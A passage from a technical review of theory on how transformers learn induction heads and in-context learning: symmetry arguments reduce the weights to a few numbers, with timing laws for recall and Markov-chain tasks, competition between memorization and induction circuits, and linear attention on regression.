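The model keeps softmax, merges the query and key matrices, and has no value matrices or feed-forward layers. Each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two as an ordinary layer does, so the vectors double in length from $2D$ to $4D$ to $8D$. Theorists call this a disentangled transformer because the outputs of different layers stay separate. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove that it can represent the same functions as an attention-only transformer if the vectors may grow with depth. The proof does not cover training, for which Muşat and colleagues offer only the intuition that the outputs of different layers are already almost perpendicular in a very wide ordinary transformer.

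### Why symmetry leaves 19 numbers

The three matrices have $4D^2$, $16D^2$ and $8D^2$ entries, or $28D^2$ in all. The proof starts from a guess about their form. For the first layer the guess is

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 M \end{bmatrix}$$

and $W_2$ and $W_3$ likewise consist of $D \times D$ blocks made from $I$ and $M$. Weights of zero have this form. If the gradient always has it too, gradient descent can never leave it. The argument for the gradient has four steps.

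1. Rotate the data. Multiply all items and labels by an orthogonal matrix $E$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and all position vectors by an orthogonal matrix $F$ that commutes with $M$. The proof assumes isotropic data, meaning that no direction is special, so the rotated sequence is exactly as likely as the original.
2. Follow the rotation forward. With weights of the assumed form, every attention score is a sum of dot products between contents, between positions, or between one position and $M$ times another. Rotation changes none of them. The attention weights therefore stay the same, the prediction turns by $E$ just as the correct label does, and the loss is unchanged.
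3. Follow it backward. Let $G$ be a block of the average gradient that links content to content. Rotating the data turns it into $E^\top G E$. But the rotated data have the same distribution, so their average gradient is also $G$. Hence $G = E^\top G E$ for every orthogonal $E$.
4. Find the matrices that satisfy this. An $E$ that flips the sign of one coordinate also flips the off-diagonal entries in that row and column of $G$, so those entries must be zero. An $E$ that swaps two coordinates swaps two diagonal entries, so these must be equal. That leaves $G = \alpha I$.

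$F$ is more restricted than $E$, and by the same reasoning a block that links positions to positions can have the form $\alpha I + \beta M$. A block that links content to positions must be zero, because setting $E = I$ and $F = -I$ gives $G = -G$.

$W_1$ has one number for content and two for positions. In $W_2$, the query and key can each use either a token's own vectors or those the first layer copied, which makes four content blocks with one number each and four position blocks with two each. $W_3$ has one number for each of the four places it can read content from. The total is $3 + 12 + 4 = 19$, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$, so at $D = 16$, 19 numbers describe how all 7,168 weights change during training.

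Isotropy is a strong requirement because it leaves the model nothing to memorize. If certain items usually came with certain labels, most rotations would break that association, and the first step would fail.

### Three numbers make the induction head

Of the 19 numbers, three were clearly larger than the rest at the end of training:

- $\alpha$ (called $\alpha_3$ above) makes each label attend to its own item in the first layer.
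- $\beta$ makes the query attend, in the second layer, to positions that hold a copy of the same item.
- $\gamma$ sends the content retrieved by the second layer to the output.

Together, the three numbers form an induction head. Muşat and colleagues tested whether the other 16 help it form by holding them at zero and training only these three. With 16 pairs and $D = 32$, the loss followed nearly the same curve as before and dropped slightly earlier. Two other combinations of sizes gave similar results. The three numbers also match those in a 2023 model by Reddy, who put the attention scores of an induction head in by hand. The symmetry argument explains how such numbers can arise from full weight matrices.

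### How long each number takes

The timing theorem concerns the model with only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, all starting at zero under gradient flow. It assumes that the input vectors are perpendicular and of length one, and that the query repeats the item of the last pair. It also uses an unusual mask that stops a position from attending to itself. Under these conditions, only the last label can hold a copy of the queried item after the first layer, and the loss has a closed form:

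$$L = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s + 2N - 1} + \frac{\gamma^2\,(s^2 + 2N - 1)}{(s + 2N - 1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\beta\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + 2N - 2}\right)$$

The fraction in the exponent is the attention that the last label pays to its item. The query's attention to that label is $s/(s+2N-1)$, which starts at $1/(2N)$. While $s$ is still close to 1 and $N$ is large, the equations of motion are approximately

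$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{\gamma\, e^\alpha}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

The output number $\gamma$ can grow from the start of training because untrained attention returns an average that includes the correct label. The label's share of that average is $1/(2N)$, so the gradient is of order $1/N$.

The equation for $\beta$ has two factors of $1/N$. One comes from the untrained first layer, which gives the last label only a weak copy of the queried item, mixed with everything before that label. The other arises because the query's attention is spread over $2N$ positions. The gradient of $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$ because sharpening the copy doesn't help until the second layer uses it.

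Muşat and colleagues count a number as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. They prove that $\gamma$ emerges first, after a time of order $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both after times of order $N^2$. The approximate equations give times of about $0.7N$, $N^2$ and $1.7N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long for all three to emerge. The matrices of the frozen-embedding model were learned in the same order.

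The model starts to answer correctly only after $\alpha$ passes the threshold of 1/2. With 100 pairs, the loss is still above 0.99 when $\alpha$ reaches the threshold, because the last label gives less than 1% of its attention to its own item. In the equations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both rise sharply soon after, at a time of about $2.5N^2$, because $\alpha$ grows as $\beta^2/2$ and this accelerates the growth of $\beta$. The quadratic law therefore also holds for the time at which the loss drops, with a larger constant.

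*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar sequence in a more complete transformer. With two labelled examples in the context and five possible labels, accuracy stayed near 50% at first. The model had learned to pick one of the two labels present, but not how to tell which was correct, much as a model with a trained $\gamma$ and untrained attention would. Induction heads emerged when the loss dropped from this plateau. Early in training, however, first-layer heads also contributed directly to the output, a path that the three-number model lacks.

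### Which assumptions the experiments relaxed

| Assumption | Needed for | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero start | Both theorems | The fuller transformer started from random weights |
| Population loss | Both theorems | Batches of 64 to 512 sequences |
| Isotropic data | 19 numbers | The fuller transformer used a fixed set of 32 tokens |
| Only $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ train | Timing | Training all weights gave similar curves |
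| Perpendicular inputs of length one | Timing | Gaussian inputs in the runs that compared 19 and three numbers |
| Query from the last pair | Timing | Any pair in those same runs |

These relaxations support the structure of the solution more than its timing. To measure how emergence times depend on $N$, Muşat and colleagues trained only the three numbers, starting from zero, on perpendicular inputs, with the query always taken from the last pair. They also lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see. The loss in this setup is identical for every sequence, so even small batches add no noise, and the experiment amounts to solving the theorem's equations numerically. The agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer also needs four times as long for twice the context.

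The exponent is also specific to this task, since Markov chains follow a different timing law. The paper suggests that text in which the same items recur close together acts like a shorter context, which might explain why such text favours in-context learning, but it doesn't test this idea.

### A wider class of tasks

In a follow-up from July 2026, Musat and colleagues replace free rotation with a weaker symmetry that allows memorization. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, and the data look the same after any relabelling that keeps partners together. Each input is a list of short blocks of tokens, with the last block incomplete. Recall of paired items and two-hop induction, in which the model looks up A, finds B, and then looks up B, both fit this description. Each block's positions get a random offset, so position is informative only within a block.

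The proof is the same as before, except that it uses relabelling and shifts of the offsets instead of rotation. Relabelling allows two maps between tokens, one from each token to itself and one from each token to its partner. For blocks of two, shifting allows two maps between positions, one to the same position and one to the previous position. A two-layer model therefore has 4 numbers in its first layer, 16 in its second and 8 in its output layer, which add up to the 28 dimensions described earlier. Counted the same way, a five-layer model has 1,428 dimensions.

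Layers in this model add their outputs, as in an ordinary transformer. This adds less realism than it seems to, because the theorem fixes the value and output matrices so that every head writes into a separate, perpendicular part of the vector. The outputs still can't overlap, and the width needed doubles with each single-head layer. The paper sketches the case of trained value matrices but doesn't prove it. It also argues that feed-forward layers preserve the result if their weights have a matching structure. That argument has a gap, because one of the permitted shifts multiplies every position vector by $-1$, and the usual nonlinear functions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, do not commute with a change of sign.

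The theorem does cover competition, such as that between memorized pairs and the induction head described earlier. Keeping only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ after training gave 75% in-context accuracy, compared with 77% for the intact model, while keeping any two of them gave 5% or less. Keeping only the number that stores memorized pairs gave a score of 99% on a test of in-weights learning. The intact model scored 22% on that test, so its other weights were apparently overriding the pairs it had memorized.

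With three layers, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models, varying the starting strength of two of the matching steps, and found it hard to predict which head would emerge. The head in layers 1 and 2 tended to emerge only if the one in layers 2 and 3 also started strong. This may be because the head in layers 2 and 3 inhibits the one in layers 1 and 3, which would otherwise benefit from the same first-layer attention as the head in layers 1 and 2.

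The low-dimensional description can also help find circuits in a trained model. The researchers trained a five-layer attention-only model with about 32 million parameters on two-hop induction and kept only the part of its weights that lay along the known directions. They then removed directions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt performance least, until the error exceeded a set limit. The remaining directions contained the expected chain of lookups and a few extras that reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that removes whole heads would miss these extras. The method needs the list of directions in advance, and the researchers had chosen the model's width so that all of them would fit.

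Both papers prove that weights that start in the low-dimensional set stay there (invariance), but not that weights that start outside move towards it (attraction). Invariance alone allows weights that start just outside the set to move further away. Zero weights lie in the set, so invariance guarantees that training from them stays there. Random starting weights almost never lie in the set, and the evidence that they move towards it is only experimental.

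### Earlier proofs that train in stages

Nichani and colleagues study sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. Every sequence has the same pattern of parents but different transition probabilities. If the parent is always the previous token, the sequence is a Markov chain. If every second token depends on the one before it, the sequence consists of item-label pairs. They prove that the gradient of the first attention layer measures how much information each earlier token gives about the current one. No earlier token gives more than the parent, so the largest entries of the gradient correspond to the parents. Their guarantee applies when the context contains many more tokens than the vocabulary, whereas the frozen-embedding theorem needs a large vocabulary. In their experiments, three blocks of the trained weights stood out, and these had the same functions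 as $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyzes training on a target that mixes two patterns, and derives that the model switches abruptly from a fixed pattern over four tokens to the induction head.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, allow several parents per token and keep a feed-forward layer and a form of normalization. They first train the feed-forward layer, which learns which earlier positions matter, then the first attention layer, and finally a single number that sharpens the second attention layer. They chose these stages for "analytical convenience". The three parts converge at exponential, polynomial and logarithmic rates respectively, so they argue that the same stages should appear when all three are trained at once. Their experiments with joint training gave similar results.

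In this sequence the first attention layer learns before the second, the reverse of the order that Muşat and colleagues derive. The two results are compatible because training starts from different points. Chen and colleagues start each first-layer head with most of its attention on a different recent position, and they give the second layer a small positive weight. The first layer therefore receives a useful gradient from the beginning, whereas $\alpha$ does not until $\beta$ has grown.

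## Learning Markov chains from context, with and without softmax

Predicting a Markov chain requires both matching and counting, and two groups have analysed how a two-layer transformer learns to do this. Edelman and colleagues study a model without softmax. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) keep softmax in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and use the symmetry of the data to reduce the weights to a few numbers. The context length $N$ is the number of symbols in the sequence.

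### A model that counts pairs

The softmax-free model has one trained vector $v$ and one trained matrix $W$. The entry $v_r$ is the weight on looking $r$ positions back, and $W$ has one entry for each pair of symbols. With $x_t$ for the symbol at position $t$, the score of symbol $i$ as the next symbol is

$$f_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_t = i\} \sum_{r=0}^{t-1} v_r\, W_{x_N,\,x_{t-r}}$$

The vector $v$ plays the role of the first attention layer, and the matrix $W$ plays the role of the second. Suppose $v_1 = 1$, all other entries of $v$ are zero, and $W$ is the identity. The inner sum is then 1 if the symbol just before position $t$ equals the current symbol $x_N$, and 0 otherwise. So $f_i$ counts how often $i$ has followed the current symbol.

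Take the sequence A B A A B A, which ends in A. Positions 2, 4 and 5 come right after an A and hold B, A and B. The scores are therefore 2 for B and 1 for A, and the best estimate for the probability of B is $(2+1)/(3+2) = 0.6$. If instead $v_0 = 1$ and every entry of $W$ is 1, the same model follows the unigram strategy. The scores are then 4 for A and 2 for B, which favours the less likely symbol.

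These scores are counts, so a softmax on the output turns counts of 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The counts also keep growing with the length of the sequence. Softmax attention avoids this problem because its weights sum to one, so the second layer returns the share of matches that each symbol followed. The softmax-free model can only compensate by rescaling its weights, but it still came close to the bigram strategy after training.

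### The odd-even pattern

Edelman and colleagues calculate the first two gradient steps for two-symbol chains, where the first symbol repeats with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$. All entries of $v$ and $W$ start at the same small value. They use a margin loss, which penalizes the model when the correct symbol's score doesn't exceed the others by a set margin, and they set the margin so high that the loss is linear in the scores.

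In the first step, the diagonal entries of $W$ grow about four times as much as the others, which is the right direction. The change in $v_r$ is, to leading order, proportional to

$$\frac{(N-r)(N-r+1)}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_1^2 + \pi_2^2\big] - \frac12\right)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the long-run frequencies of the two symbols. The first factor shrinks as $r$ grows because fewer positions have a symbol that far back. The second factor would be zero if both symbols were always equally common, so this step reflects only how unequal the frequencies are. It raises $v_0$ most and gives no hint that $v_1$ is the entry that matters. Only in the second step, when $W$ is already partly diagonal, does $v_1$ grow fastest. The second layer thus learns before the first, as in the frozen-embedding model.

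The second step also raises other entries of $v$. The reason is easiest to see when $a = b$. Let $\lambda = 2a - 1$, which is positive for chains that tend to repeat and negative for chains that tend to alternate. Symbols $r$ positions apart then have correlation $\lambda^r$. Looking $r$ positions back helps if the symbol found $r$ steps after an earlier copy of the current symbol resembles the next symbol. That resemblance has strength $\lambda^r \cdot \lambda$. If $a$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its average over chains is

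$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^{r+1}\big] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{r+2} & r \text{ odd} \\[4pt] 0 & r \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

Repeating and alternating chains push $v_r$ in the same direction at odd distances, and their pushes cancel at even distances. Distance 1 therefore gets a push of 1/3 and distance 3 a push of 1/5, although the final solution needs only distance 1.

Edelman and colleagues then looked for and found this pattern in a two-layer attention-only transformer with softmax and relative position vectors. Shortly before the induction head formed, the first layer's position weights were larger at odd distances than at even ones, at least for the nearest positions. This strongly supports the simplified model, because the pattern is useless to the trained transformer and so must come from the course of training, which the model is meant to describe.

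### The missing plateau

The simplified model does worse on the most visible feature of training, because it largely skips the transformer's long plateau near the unigram strategy. (One-layer transformers never got noticeably past that strategy, even with eight times as much training.)

Edelman and colleagues suggest that the first gradient step explains the transformer's plateau. That step raises $v_0$ most, and a large $v_0$ with a nearly uniform $W$ is the unigram strategy. If $W$ changes slowly, the model moves towards that strategy before it learns $v_1$. They present this as a belief about transformers, and a model that barely shows the plateau is weak evidence for it.

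Their better evidence comes from training transformers on two-symbol chains in which symbol frequencies ranged from uninformative to sufficient for the best prediction. Transformers trained where the frequencies were uninformative learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The unigram strategy therefore seems to delay the bigram strategy rather than lead to it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a reason. Strategies that use too short a history are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. The paper adds that Chen and colleagues could not have seen these stages in their analysis, because their starting weights already make different heads attend to different recent tokens.

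The softmax-free model's main training theorem also changes the data. It proves that two gradient steps lead to the bigram strategy for two-symbol chains, under these conditions:

- The first step uses the original chains, with $a$ and $b$ drawn separately.
- The second step uses only chains with $a = b$, drawn from within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2.
- Before the second step, weight decay erases the previous values of the weights.

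For long sequences, the resulting scores are the bigram counts times a factor of order $\varepsilon^4$, with an error of order $\varepsilon^6$. Edelman and colleagues compare this schedule to curriculum learning, in which training moves on to harder examples. But in every chain of the second step, both symbols are equally common in the long run, so the schedule removes the signal that keeps transformers on the plateau. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how training leaves the plateau when that signal is present, or why the second phase takes longer. The proof uses a learning rate of order $1/N^2$ in the first step and a larger one, of order $1/N$, in the second, but the paper's main text describes the first rate as larger.

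### Eight numbers with softmax

Gibson and colleagues start from a much fuller transformer, with two layers that each have one attention head and a nonlinear feed-forward layer, plus normalization and trained embeddings of width 64. The chains have ten symbols. The plateau appears when this transformer is trained, and they simplify the model in five steps to explain how training leaves the plateau.

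1. Replace the trained embeddings with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the symbol's own place and 0 elsewhere.
2. Assume that each layer's value matrix writes into its own part of the vector. Each layer can then append its output, as in the disentangled transformer, and both the value matrices and the first feed-forward layer drop out.
3. Replace rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, with a trained number for each distance that is added to the attention score.
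4. Replace the second feed-forward layer with a weighted average. The final vector has four parts, each of which is a probability distribution over symbols, so their average is a valid prediction.
5. Apply the symmetry of the data. Relabelling the ten symbols leaves the distribution of chains unchanged, so in each block of weights all diagonal entries receive the same gradient, and so do all off-diagonal entries. The off-diagonal value adds the same amount to every attention score, and softmax cancels it. One number per block remains.

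Write $A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ for the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ in layer $\ell$. The prediction is

$$\hat\pi = w_A\, x_N + w_B \sum_i A^{(1)}_{Ni} x_i + w_C \sum_i A^{(2)}_{Ni} x_i + w_D \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A^{(2)}_{Ni} A^{(1)}_{ij} x_j$$

where $x_i$ is now the one-hot vector of the symbol at position $i$. The four terms are the routes by which a symbol can reach the output: directly, through either attention layer, or through both. Their weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so three of them are free. The first layer's attention has one number for matching symbols. The second layer's has four, one for each pairing of own and copied symbols, as in the recall model. That makes eight, plus the trained numbers for each distance.

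When Gibson and colleagues trained this model on new chains in every sequence, they left the attention matrices unconstrained, and the diagonal form still appeared. Apart from the weights of the four routes, only two numbers, $\delta$ and $\beta$, grew substantially. In the first layer, $\delta$ makes each position attend to the previous one. In the second layer, $\beta$ makes the final position attend to positions that hold a copy of the current symbol. When $w_C = 1$ and both numbers are large, the prediction is exactly the share of times each symbol followed the current one. The three numbers that Muşat and colleagues found in the recall task have the same functions.

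At moderate values of $\beta$, softmax also gives some weight to positions that match poorly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies this in a disentangled two-layer model on Markov data and finds that soft matching produces a smoothed estimate that combines exact and partial matches. Hard counting is the limiting case of this estimate.

### Two weak biases

The softmax model is almost on the plateau before training begins. With all scores at zero, attention is uniform, and three of the four routes return the frequencies of the symbols in the sequence. The fourth predicts a repeat of the last symbol, which is a bad guess on average, so its weight $w_A$ soon falls to zero. This leaves the unigram strategy, with $w_B = w_C = w_D = 1/3$.

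This suggests why the two simplified models differ. With uniform softmax attention, the model already implements the unigram strategy, but each position gets only $1/N$ of the attention, which weakens any signal towards a better strategy. Without softmax, the model has to learn both strategies, and its first step already favours the diagonal of $W$. Neither paper tests this explanation by adding only softmax to the smaller model.

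A rough calculation that replaces sums over the sequence with their expected values gives no slope on the plateau. The lowest-order term in the loss is proportional to $\beta\delta$, so making both numbers negative would lower the loss as much as making both positive, but would lead away from the induction head. Gibson and colleagues show that this calculation discards two small effects, both of which push toward the induction head.

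The first bias acts on $\delta$. In a random chain, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one before the current symbol, because some symbols tend to repeat and two repeats in a row return the chain to the same symbol. The probability of being back after two steps, summed over the ten starting symbols, averages 1.08, compared with 1 for independent draws. Attending to the previous position therefore improves the prediction a little through the route $w_B$, which copies from the first layer straight to the output. The finished induction head doesn't use this route.

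The second bias acts on $\beta$ and is the same kind of signal that let the second key matrix of the frozen-embedding model learn while the first layer's attention was still uniform. When a frequent successor of the current symbol appears at position $i$, the first layer's average there contains slightly more of the current symbol than usual, by an amount of order $1/i$. Attending to such positions therefore favours that successor. Over all positions, these contributions add up to the harmonic sum $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N \approx \log N$.

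Near the plateau, the two numbers then follow

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N} + \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}\,\beta$$

Here $F = 9/110 \approx 0.08$ is the excess in the return probability. The constant $I$ measures how strongly the next symbol depends on the current one, and is positive whenever such dependence exists. Both numbers grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they are of order one, the exponentials in softmax amplify them and the loss falls abruptly.

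### The formation time and its tests

Since $\beta$ is the faster of the two, it determines how long the plateau lasts:

$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{\log N} \quad \text{(fixed length)}, \qquad \tau \sim \frac{2N}{(\log N)^2} \quad \text{(autoregressive)}$$

In fixed-length training, the loss counts only the prediction after $N$ symbols. In autoregressive training, it counts the prediction after every symbol, so the gradient averages over all shorter lengths, where the bias is stronger. Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols should multiply the time by 3.2 in fixed-length training and by 2.6 in autoregressive training. The time scales as $N^2$ in the recall task, where only one earlier position holds the answer, whereas every position in a Markov chain adds to the signal.

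Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by removing one bias. After generating each sequence, they resampled its second-to-last symbol, which removes the excess of returns but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. The equation for $\delta$ then loses its constant term, so $\delta$ should grow only through its coupling to $\beta$, as $t^2$ instead of $t$. In the reduced model, $\delta$ did grow as $t^2$, while $\beta$ still grew in proportion to $t$. This tests the theory more sharply than comparing loss curves, because the intervention changes a single term in the equation, and the new exponent can be predicted from it in advance.

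The predicted formation time also fitted both the reduced model and a two-layer transformer trained at fixed length. This transformer lacked the first feed-forward layer, used a trained number for each distance, and was optimised using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

In further experiments, Gibson and colleagues restored trained embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and a nonlinear output network with two hidden layers. This model still appended the layers' outputs and had neither normalization nor a feed-forward layer between the attention layers. They also varied the position encoding and the optimiser. The main alternative to SGD was AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients.

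| Position encoding | Optimiser | Fixed length | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained number per distance | SGD | Fits $N/\log N$ | Consistent with $N/(\log N)^2$ |
| Trained number per distance | AdamW | Still depends on $N$, which the paper attributes to noise from small batches | Roughly constant |
| Rotary | AdamW | Prediction fails | Prediction fails |

The fits for SGD had a free offset and scale, with three random seeds per point, so they support roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than an exact logarithm. The theory can explain why AdamW removes the dependence on $N$. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, which cancels any factor that shrinks all gradients equally. Rotary encodings are harder to explain because they mix position into the same weights that match content. The rotary models were trained only with AdamW, so we don't know whether the law would hold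 for them with SGD.

These limits apply to the fuller transformer that Gibson and colleagues set out to explain, which is trained with AdamW and uses rotary encodings, so the law probably doesn't predict how long its plateau lasts. The two biases may still explain why training leaves the plateau in the right direction, since AdamW changes the size of an update more than its sign.

The growth rates also depend on the starting weights. In the restored model, $\beta$ is a product of several trained matrices. When the attention matrices started large, $\beta$ grew fast enough to make $\delta$ grow partly as $t^2$ even with both biases present. When they started small, neither $\beta$ nor $\delta$ followed a simple power of $t$. The clean contrast between $t$ and $t^2$ therefore holds in the reduced model but not in transformers in general.

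### What feed-forward layers add

Gibson and colleagues traced the induction head in their fuller transformer by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences. As in the reduced model, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second matched that symbol. But the second layer's queries, keys and values came mostly through the first feed-forward layer, which the reduced model leaves out, so the two models compute the same function along different paths.

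If the next symbol depends on the last two, an induction head has to match pairs instead of single symbols. Edelman and colleagues found that attention-only transformers with three heads per layer learned to do this in stages, moving from the unigram to the bigram to the trigram strategy, while those with one head per layer never progressed beyond the bigram strategy. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that one head per layer is enough for histories of any length $k$ if the transformer also has nonlinear feed-forward layers and normalization.

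In that construction, the first attention layer summarizes the $k$ symbols before each position as a weighted average, with weights in powers of three so that their order can be recovered. The feed-forward layer isolates the oldest symbol in the summary, removes it and adds the current one. Each position then holds two summaries, one ending just before it and one ending with it. The second attention layer compares the final position's summary of the latest $k$ symbols with the earlier summaries and attends where they match. The theorem shows that a transformer can represent this computation, not that training will find it. The same paper's training proof covers only $k = 1$, with the position weights trained first and a single attention parameter afterwards, and assumes that the feed-forward layer already works.

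The attention-only model also leaves out memorization. Edelman and colleagues draw a new chain for every sequence, and *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that this assumes unlimited data. Gibson and colleagues instead draw each training sequence from a fixed set of $K$ chains, so $K$ is the task diversity. A model can then store the transition probabilities of all $K$ chains in its weights and use the context only to identify the chain. This combines in-weights and in-context learning, and it needs less context. With 128 chains, ideal identification from pairs of symbols is nearly as good as it can get after about 100 symbols, while counting transitions needs about 10,000 to do as well.

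In the circuit that memorizes, the first attention layer copies the previous symbol, and the first feed-forward layer turns each pair of neighbours into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without selecting matches. The second feed-forward layer combines the average, which the paper calls a task vector, with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities.

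A linear layer can't do the first feed-forward layer's job. Compare a sequence that repeats A B with one that repeats A A B B. Both contain equally many As and Bs, but their transitions differ. A linear layer gives the pair AB the vector $u_A + w_B$, one part for each symbol. The first sequence contains the pairs AB and BA, and the second contains AA, AB, BB and BA, all in equal shares. In both cases, the average is

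$$\tfrac12\,(u_A + u_B + w_A + w_B)$$

so the information about transitions is gone.

An intervention supports this account of the circuit. In a transformer trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model read a sequence from another. The model then predicted the next symbol from the current one using the first chain's transition probabilities. However, for 64 and 128 chains, the traced circuit reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on its own, and the researchers had to restore many more connections.

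### Two thresholds in the number of chains

The transformer leaves the unigram plateau by memorizing when it is trained on few chains and by forming an induction head when it is trained on more than about 94, and the switch between the two is sharp as the number of chains grows. Of 64 transformers trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed the head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

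Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits, one that memorizes the chains and an induction head. The prediction can be treated as a mixture in which one circuit has weight $\vartheta$ and the other $1-\vartheta$. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its own weight. An early lead for one circuit therefore leaves the other with little gradient, even if the slower circuit would eventually predict better. More chains take longer to memorize, while the induction head takes about the same time to learn regardless of their number. The threshold is the number of chains at which the two circuits take equally long.

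Two interventions moved the threshold as this account predicts:

- Cutting the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous symbol to a tenth slowed the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. The forward computation stayed the same, so the cause has to be the speed of learning.
- Telling the second feed-forward layer which chain had produced each sequence made memorizing faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.

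Between the first threshold and the second, at about 7,000 chains, in-context learning emerges and then fades. The induction head forms first and much later gives way to memorization, because stored probabilities achieve a lower training loss. The time until this happens grows with the number of chains $K$, roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so above 7,000 the induction head should remain permanently. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from smaller sets of chains. Another extrapolation, from the share of chains that a transformer memorizes, gives about 5,000.

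The later threshold appears to reflect capacity rather than speed. To study it, Gibson and colleagues built another simplified model, which keeps the feed-forward layers, freezes the embeddings at random values, and replaces both attention layers with fixed operations. The first feed-forward layer receives each pair of neighbouring symbols directly, and a plain average produces the task vector. When they removed one of the two hidden layers from the second feed-forward network, memorizing stopped helping at a tenth as many chains. The depth of the first network made almost no difference. Retrieving the right probabilities is therefore harder than identifying the chain.

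This model also generalized to new chains, although it can't form an induction head. To do so, it needed many training chains and a task vector with at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry of a ten-by-ten table of transitions. The fuller transformer behaved similarly when the researchers kept its second attention layer uniform, which prevents matching. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a transformer has an induction head.

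## Linear attention on linear regression and the solution that training finds

In linear regression, the model has to combine information from every example in the context into an estimate. One layer of linear attention can do this approximately. The layer is simple enough that theorists know its best weights exactly and can prove that gradient flow reaches them. The context length $N$ is the number of examples, and $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

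### One layer takes one gradient step

Each example is a single token $(x_n, y_n)$, and the query token is $(x_q, 0)$. The layer writes its prediction into the query's empty last entry. Only the last row of the value matrix affects that entry. Call this row $(u^\top, v)$, where $v$ is the weight on the label. The query's label is zero, so only the first $d$ columns of the merged query-key matrix matter. They consist of a square block $Q$ and a row $r^\top$ below it. Ignoring the query's attention to itself, the prediction is

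$$\hat y_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(u^\top x_n + v\,y_n\big)\big(x_n^\top Q\,x_q + y_n\, r^\top x_q\big)$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them contain $y_n$ twice or not at all, so they stay the same when the hidden vector $w$ changes sign, although the right answer changes sign. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, these two terms can only add error. The remaining two combine into

$$\hat y_q = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n x_n\Big)^{\!\top} A\, x_q, \qquad A = vQ + u r^\top$$

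Up to sign, the sum in brackets is the gradient at $w' = 0$ of the squared-error loss on the context, $L(w') = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n (w'^\top x_n - y_n)^2$. The prediction therefore comes from the single gradient-descent step from zero described earlier, with the matrix $A$ in place of the step size $\eta$. Such a matrix, called a preconditioner, can set a different step size for each direction.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and tested whether training finds it. They trained one layer on tasks with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. Its weights also nearly matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, which is needed because doubling $v$ and halving $Q$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. Averaging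 the trained and constructed weights gave the same loss.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that no weights for the linear attention layer do better than those that implement one step of gradient descent when inputs and tasks are standard Gaussian, even with noisy labels. The best estimate of $w$ from a given context comes from ridge regression, a form of least squares that allows for noise. The layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its estimate and the ridge estimate. The layer can't reduce that distance to zero, because ridge regression inverts a matrix and the layer only multiplies and adds.

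The proof replaces the ridge estimate with a multiple of $\sum_n y_n x_n$ and shows that this does not change the gradient of the loss at any setting of the weights. This follows from the rotation argument used for the recall model, which makes the relevant averages multiples of the identity. The layer can match the new target exactly, so matching it is optimal.

### Five dimensions, twenty examples

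Take $d = 5$, $N = 20$, noiseless labels, and standard Gaussian inputs and tasks. By symmetry the best $A$ is a number $a$ times the identity. Write $S = \frac1N\sum_n x_n x_n^\top$ for the covariance of the inputs in the context. Since $y_n = w^\top x_n$, the layer's estimate of $w$ is $aSw$. Its expected squared error, as a share of the variance of the right answer, is

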